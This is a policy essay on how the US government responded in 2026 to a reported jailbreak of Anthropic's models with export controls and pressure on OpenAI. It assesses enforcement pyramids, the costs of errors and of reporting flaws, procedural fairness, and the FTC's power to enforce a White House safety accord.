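The American government used force against a frontier developer in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, citing risks to national security. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide. The trouble had started when Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that government and industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a response. One person familiar with the events thought that such a standard might have prevented the controls.

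The government lifted the order after 18 days. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe this as the result of informal negotiation, not a court ruling or a published decision. Meanwhile, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI restricted the release at first, then announced a wide one after talks with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

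The order worked as a demonstration of force. Anthropic took its best products off the market at once, something no voluntary pledge had ever made a leading developer do. OpenAI then accepted limits without being ordered to, and Altman told CNBC that companies now needed to be confident in their safety claims. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this effect, since a regulator that publicly uses its strongest power once may seldom have to use it again.

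But getting a model withdrawn is different from making it safe. Nobody has shown that the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the withdrawal or that the talks made the models much safer. The government also went almost directly from a rival's report to a near-total ban. With an enforcement pyramid, officials could have asked for a fix by a certain date, then imposed a fine, then limited access to vetted customers. Export controls, designed for a different purpose, offered few of these steps.

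Officials had little expertise to draw on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needed $84 million a year, according to Axios. President Trump had also cancelled an earlier order that gave the government a routine source of the information it suddenly needed. The order required companies to share their safety test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards.

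An agency that can punish firms but lacks the expertise to judge their safety reports can end up punishing mostly honest firms. Suppose it receives 100 reports, of which five are dishonest. Its reviewers catch four of the five, but they also misjudge a tenth of the honest ones. The agency would penalize four dishonest reports and nine or ten honest ones, so about 70% of the penalties would be mistakes. Better reviewers would make fewer of these mistakes, while larger penalties would only make each mistake more expensive for an honest firm.

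Such an order may also discourage companies from reporting problems. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earned a tenth of it from its newest model, an 18-day withdrawal would cost it about $250 million. If reporting a jailbreak of its own model had a one in five chance of leading to such an order, the report would cost it $50 million on average. Amazon's report cost Amazon much less. A competitor could even report a minor flaw to get a rival's model off the market, and officials without technical staff would struggle to tell that the flaw was minor.

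The lack of a clear procedure is a separate problem. According to *Improving Regulatory Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1993), people's acceptance of a decision depends much more on whether they think the procedure was fair than on whether they won. Fair procedures, on this account, are impartial and ethical, treat like cases alike, and give people a say and a chance to correct errors. Anthropic had a say because it negotiated. But without a standard for jailbreaks, nobody could check whether officials would treat a similar flaw in another company's model the same way. Appealing is also difficult because the White House says it did not make the decision.

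Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Instability matters in the repeated game because a firm that expects the next order to depend on the president's mood gains little from careful conduct and may do better to spend on lobbying. A defender of the June order could fairly answer that Congress had passed nothing and that a president facing a dangerous model had to use whatever power he had. That would justify acting in an emergency, but it would not justify failing to set rules before the next one.

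### Can the Federal Trade Commission enforce the White House accord?

The Federal Trade Commission could easily show that a signatory of the White House accord had no auditor, but it would struggle to act against a signatory that called its weak controls "robust". A deceptive claim is broadly one that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. The commission would therefore have to show what "robust" meant to customers and prove that the controls fell short of that standard.

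Even a successful case might not hurt a developer much at first, because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. It obtains an order to stop, often through a settlement, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The penalties can become very large, but they can take years to impose. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a privacy order from 2012, and a frontier developer may release a dozen models in seven years.

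The commission's power to punish deception also does little to stop a company from openly changing its policy. If a signatory announced that it would no longer use an outside auditor, as Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause, customers would have little ground to say that it had misled them. The commission might still object to the company's earlier claims, but it could not easily make the company keep the auditor.

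The accord does not settle two other questions raised by the Cato Institute: whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government would wait for the FTC's case to end before imposing further sanctions. If the government would not wait, the signatories have more to fear from another order like the one in June than from the FTC.
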